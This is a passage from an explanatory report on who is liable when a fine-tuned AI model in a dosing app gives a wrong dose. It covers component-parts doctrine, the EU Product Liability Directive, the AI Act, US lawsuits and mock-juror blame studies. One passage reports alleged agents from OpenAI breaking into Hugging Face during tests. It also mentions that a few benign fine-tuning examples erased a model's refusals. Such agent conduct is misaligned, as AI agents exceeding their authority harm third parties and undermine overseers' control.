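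This is still one author's study of an artificial chain. Arslan chose the types of defect, and one person checked a sample of the cases. The deletion test was not part of the registered plan. The simulation did not produce the messages described in that plan, and the auditor's reports differed from them. A planned analysis of how much evidence the reports contained did not take place. The study tested only AI auditors, so it gives no evidence of how a human investigator would behave.

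The simulated agents also had no money at stake. At first they seemed bad at tracing faults to their own company, but the pattern disappeared once Arslan allowed for each agent's distance from the defect. Real companies must consider customers and lawyers, so their stated suspicions may be less reliable than the agents'.

Even so, Arslan's main design lesson, that auditors need evidence independent of the conclusions they are checking, seems sound. Reed and colleagues argue that each company's responsibility should reflect its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. An auditor can't judge these fairly from the companies' own verdicts.

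In the medication case, D should give the auditor the patient's record, the exact text its app sent to B, the model's answer and the version number. B should add its training examples, and C its test questions. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a company can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. D could also have the auditor record its own finding before seeing what A, B and C suspect. This might keep some of the benefit of a correct suspicion, though Arslan did not test this.

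Thompson's 2014 article adds that investigators should be independent and willing to name individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming anyone, and wrote that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations, because nobody could tell which jobs needed to change. Thompson wants investigators to separate individual mistakes from organisational faults, then have named people monitor those faults. A, B and D could each name someone to look after a handover, starting by checking that the weight arrives with its unit.

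## Who is legally liable along the chain

If A, B and D can't agree on what caused the overdose, the child's family can ask a court to decide who pays. Courts have dealt with faulty parts from outside suppliers for more than a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), a wheel with bad wooden spokes had collapsed under Donald MacPherson's Buick and thrown him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect, and that Buick had not carried one out.

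Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer who had bought the car. New York's highest court disagreed and ruled that the maker of a finished car must carry out ordinary tests on its parts, whoever made them. The judges left open whether MacPherson could also have sued the maker of the wheel. By the same reasoning, if a few test questions in pounds would have revealed the fault, D could not excuse itself by saying it had bought the model from B.

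MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, which is hard for someone who can't see inside the factory. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the Californian judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. He reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among the public (quoted in Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). American courts later adopted this rule, called strict liability, for many products. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* follows the line of cases from the wheel and the bottle to a power saw in 1983 and then to digital products.

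### Suing the maker of a part

Later courts answered the question about the wheel maker with the component parts doctrine. According to Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part itself was defective, if building it in made the product defective, or if the supplier helped substantially to build it in. The American Law Institute's restatement of the law, which many courts follow, combines the last two conditions, so the supplier must have helped substantially and the result must have been a defective product. A company that sells sound bolts therefore isn't liable when a builder uses too few of them.

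A published the base model's weights and had no part in B's work. If the model handled pounds correctly before B fine-tuned it, A would have a good defence. If it already misread pounds, the family could argue that the component was defective. A might reply that nobody had sold the model as a dose calculator.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue that the doctrine depends on treating the part and the product as separate, which a fine-tuned model does not allow. An expert could take the wheel off MacPherson's car and examine the spokes. After fine-tuning, the weights from A also contain what the model learned from B's examples. A court would have to work out what B changed and how each change was connected to the harm, which would make the trial longer and more expensive.

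The argument is strongest when A's weakness and B's training do little harm separately but a lot together, because neither company alone supplied the defective part. It is weaker in simpler cases. If A's weights are public, an expert can ask the original model the same question, and if B used LoRA, the expert can remove B's addition and repeat the test. This is slower than inspecting a wheel spoke, but courts already hear technical evidence about drugs and aircraft.

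A second obstacle is that liability usually covers only harm that a company could have foreseen. Wang, Selbst and colleagues note that nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Similarly, A had never heard of D. However, Blycha and colleagues point out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. A developer could foresee that somebody would ask its model about medicine. Wang, Selbst and colleagues don't want to exempt developers either, because a few of them control the models that everyone else depends on.

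### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, which also appears in the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, was "after 9 December". Neither set of rules would have covered products launched on 9 December, because the old rules cover only products from before that date. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

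Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they may not make its protection stronger or weaker unless the directive allows it. The family would sue under that national law. In a country that missed the deadline, the family generally could not rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here in the text prepared for signature. Its recitals, which explain its articles, include AI systems and make no distinction between software on a device and software reached through the cloud, so B gains nothing by selling access instead of weights. Information is not a product, and the recitals give e-books and "mere source code" as examples. A might argue that a file of weights is only information too. That seems doubtful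 for a file meant to run as part of a program, but there have been no cases yet.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the recitals, a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning in the model card that the model "may generate harmful content" would therefore do little to protect B in court.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and its liability covers faulty components that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. The manufacturer of such a component is liable as well. So is anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

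- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee; and
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

B created a new hazard by turning a general-purpose model into one that advises on medicines. If A had foreseen medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, B could argue that the first condition was not met. But B would gain little from this argument, because a company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer anyway.

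A has a better chance of escaping liability. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects, but the software's author cannot. A volunteer who publishes a model would usually be exempt, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services might not be, since a product can be free of charge and still part of a business.

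The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover lost profits, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. Only people, not companies, can claim.

### What the family would have to prove

The family would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anyone had been careless. If they can show that their claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass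 bottle, and a dose more than twice the correct amount may be just as obvious a malfunction.

Some cases will remain too difficult to prove even after disclosure. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the family shows they are likely. According to the recitals, people who sue over an AI system do not have to explain its technical features or how those features make the case harder to prove.

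A company can rebut any of these presumptions, so the job of swapping models and repeating the failing question would fall mainly on A, B and D, which have the records and the computers. The family would probably never need to know whether the error began in the base model or the fine-tuning.

The directive also gives companies several defences, which they have to prove. One is that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence doesn't apply if the defect came from software that the manufacturer still controls, so B could not use it to excuse a bad update to the model it hosts. Another is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would fail here because one question in pounds would have revealed the defect. Member states can withdraw this second defence for some products.

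A modifier can escape liability if the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. A garage that replaced a car's engine could use this defense by showing that the brakes failed. B would find it much harder to identify an unaffected part of a model, because the weights it changed contribute to every answer. B could show that A's original model makes the same mistake, but a court would have to decide whether that was enough. The American doctrine makes it hard to say which company supplied the faulty part, and under the EU rule the modifier would bear much of that difficulty.

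### Who would pay for the wrong dose

Suppose the overdose happened in the EU and the products were launched after the new rules took effect. D built the app for its own use, so D is its manufacturer. B's model is a component of the app, and A's base model is a component of B's model.

| Where the fault began | Whom the family could claim from | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A's base model misread pounds | D, B and perhaps A | Whether A published the weights as part of its business |
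| B's examples taught the model to treat every weight as kilograms | D and B | Whether A's original model gets the dose right |
| D's software dropped the word "pounds" | D | Whether B should have refused a weight without a unit |
| Nobody can tell | D and probably B | Whether B can rebut the presumptions |

D appears in every row because it is liable for the whole app, including the model inside it. C made no product, so the directive does not cover it, however narrow its test was, and it appears in no row. B could sue C for breach of contract, or D could try suing C for negligence, but C could reply that it tested exactly what B asked it to.

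When two or more companies are liable for the same injury, their liability is joint and several, so the family can collect the whole sum from any one of them. If the damages are €100,000, D may have to pay it all and then try to recover part from B and A. Suppose a court later sets D's share at €30,000, B's at €50,000 and A's at €20,000. If B has gone bankrupt, D could lose B's €50,000, but the child still has the full sum.

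D could also have given up its claim against B in advance. The directive allows a customer that builds a small company's software into its own product to agree not to seek repayment from that company. According to the recitals, the aim is to support innovation. D would be unwise to agree to this for a model that calculates doses, though such an agreement makes sense for harmless office software. No contract can reduce what the companies owe the family.

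D might try to blame the parent for not noticing the error. The directive allows a company's liability to be reduced for a mistake by the injured person or by someone that person is responsible for. A child is not responsible for a parent, so on this wording the parent's mistake should not reduce the child's compensation.

If A is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or from A's authorised representative. This rule is easy to apply to shipped goods, but it is less clear who imports a file that anyone can download.

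### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act affects who pays compensation, though it provides none itself, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective. Most of the Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a system. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer has that role but must cooperate with the new one. Software that recommends doses is probably high-risk, and D would be its provider, not merely a deployer, because it built the app.

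If B fine-tunes a general-purpose model, it may become the provider of the new version and so have to document it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested an indicative threshold, under which B becomes the provider if its changes used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

Few modifiers will come close to the threshold. For a given model, the computing used in training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Suppose A trained on 15 trillion tokens, the small units into which a model splits text. If B trained on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, it used 7.5 million tokens, one two-millionth as many as A. B would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold.

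The threshold is easy to calculate and spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork. But it measures how much compute a modifier used, not how much the model changed, and in experiments by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to ruin a model's refusals. Wang, Selbst and colleagues criticise all compute thresholds because they miss harmful systems that used little compute and catch harmless ones that used a lot. They would use such thresholds only as a last resort.

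The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast transcript. It can demand information from companies and fine them. But the amendments of 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 25, which is in the same part of the Act, should follow the same timetable. A family whose child received a wrong dose in 2027 would therefore have to look for a breach of some other law, such as the law on medical devices.

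### The liability law that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover lawsuits claiming that a company was at fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that the company's fault had caused the AI's output. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it on 6 October. They add that EU law has no general system of civil liability specific to AI.

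The European Parliament debated reviving such rules on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split within the majority that supports the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said nobody praises a phone charger as innovative when it blows up at home, and its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook.

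Neither side's argument quite fits the law. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company whose AI injures someone will be liable much as the maker of the charger is. And the AI Act, which Kokalari called sufficient, gives an injured person no compensation. The better argument for a new law is that the directive leaves out some harms. A job applicant rejected because of a biased model can't claim under it, and neither can a company hacked by an AI agent. Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development as well, when there may not yet be a product on the market.

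### Cases in the United States

According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American state has enacted strict liability specifically for AI products, so plaintiffs have to rely on older law. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing the component parts doctrine. The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for the purposes of the claim and declined, for the time being, to rule that the chatbot's answers were speech.

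She also let the claim against Google as a component maker continue, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The ruling would do little to help a family sue A, which published a file and had no further contact with B.

Other cases concern companies further down the chain. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. Blycha and colleagues correctly describe the Workday ruling as permission for the claim to continue, although *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility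 Flows* presents it as a finding of liability.

California has since barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to A, B and D. Each can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than the others, so AB 316 does not settle how they divide the cost.

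State governments have begun to sue too. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint, filed on 1 June, that includes claims of negligence and strict liability.

*People v. OpenAI Foundation*, which California filed on 16 November 2026, is about a developer's own tests. That July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants court orders, the return of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each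 violation by each defendant.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The state relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which can apply even if no one bought a defective product. If the state wins, a developer could be liable for harm its model does before the first handover.

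### Who should bear the loss

Joint and several liability is best for the child, because the family needs to find only one company that can pay. It also gives D a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But it can be very unfair to the company with money. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one company is 1 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss, a second is 98 per cent at fault, and the victim is responsible for the remaining 1 per cent. The victim could collect $99,000 from the first company alone. A chain of clinics facing this risk might decide not to use AI at all, even where it would prevent more errors than it caused.

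Many American states instead make each company pay only its own share, at least in some cases. Colorado adopted a version of this rule in 2026 for discrimination claims over automated decisions, with courts dividing fault between developers and deployers. This rule is fairer to D, but if B is bankrupt, the child loses B's share. Someone also has to work out the shares. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes grading each company by how specific its intentions were and how much it could foresee, but lists "who owes what share" as one of four problems that still need reform.

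Courts could put the burden of proof on the companies, so each would have to pay in full unless it proved its share was smaller. This would encourage them to keep logs and old versions of their models. It would also favour A, which can afford experts, over B, which may not be able to repeat its fine-tuning ten times for a trial.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In the United States a jury often divides the fault, and some jurors want to blame the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes when people can't assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave each of them two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data.

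The participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) had blamed the AI at least once. Three participants began with the same division in the manuscript case but revised it differently.

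| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third moved the AI's share, and some of the deployer's, to the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the victim or the user ends up with more than a reference share. If the reference gives the AI's whole share to the deployer, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 per cent). If the reference allows a proportional increase, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent).

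The lower figure, 27 per cent, is safer because the higher one depends on the view that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer does for its staff. Even the lower figure may be too high. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI as an option both times, so some people may just have changed their minds. Where people had assigned the AI 10 per cent of the fault or less, a shift of just over one percentage point was also enough to count.

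In the last part, the researchers explained how fault determines payment and showed the sums on a live calculator. A third of the participants learned only rules under which payments rise steadily with fault. The others also learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, under which a company at even slight fault may owe all the damages. Sympathetic jurors might therefore invent a little fault for a rich company. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned such a rule. None of those who explained the change mentioned the rule.

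Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, as Nevada and Oregon already allow for some toxic spills. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin. Joint and several liability had an estimated effect of 0.6 percentage points, with a range from −6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect is still possible. When the researchers pooled all four threshold rules, they found a small shift of 3.9 points in the victim's favour. The participants also worked alone, unlike real jurors, who argue with one another.

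The proposal would not help a victim who bears the AI's share, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers without any increase for the user. The experiment also treats the developer and the deployer as one company, so it can't show how jurors would divide the fault among A, B and D.

### Duties by role, and contracts

The software industry would rather start with each company's duties. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a policy paper from a software trade association, argues that a company's responsibilities should fit its role and the information it has. Privacy law already similarly distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that only process it for them.

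The principle is reasonable, since it would be pointless to make A test D's patient records. But the child could still receive the wrong dose even if each company did everything its role required, because nobody's role might include checking that the weight arrived with its unit. This can happen with integrators, the companies that build a model into an application, which by BSA's own description usually have little direct insight into the model's development or its later use. A list of duties also leaves open who pays when everyone has met them, so the list could work alongside joint and several liability but can't replace it.

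Companies can settle much of this between themselves with an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of liability between developer and deployer to contracts because they expect both to be corporations that can negotiate. D and B could agree that B pays for errors in the model and D pays for errors in the patient record. This is quicker than a trial, and they can set the terms before anyone is hurt.

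B has much less power to negotiate with A. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply the software "as is" and disclaim liability, and B accepted those terms when it downloaded the weights. B may have promised to cover D's losses, even from errors caused by A's model, without any such promise from A to B.

An indemnity is also worth only what the company behind it can pay. If ten children received wrong doses and a court awarded each family €100,000, a firm of B's size might fail before repaying D. D could require B to carry insurance. Before setting a price, an insurer would want to know which units B had tested.
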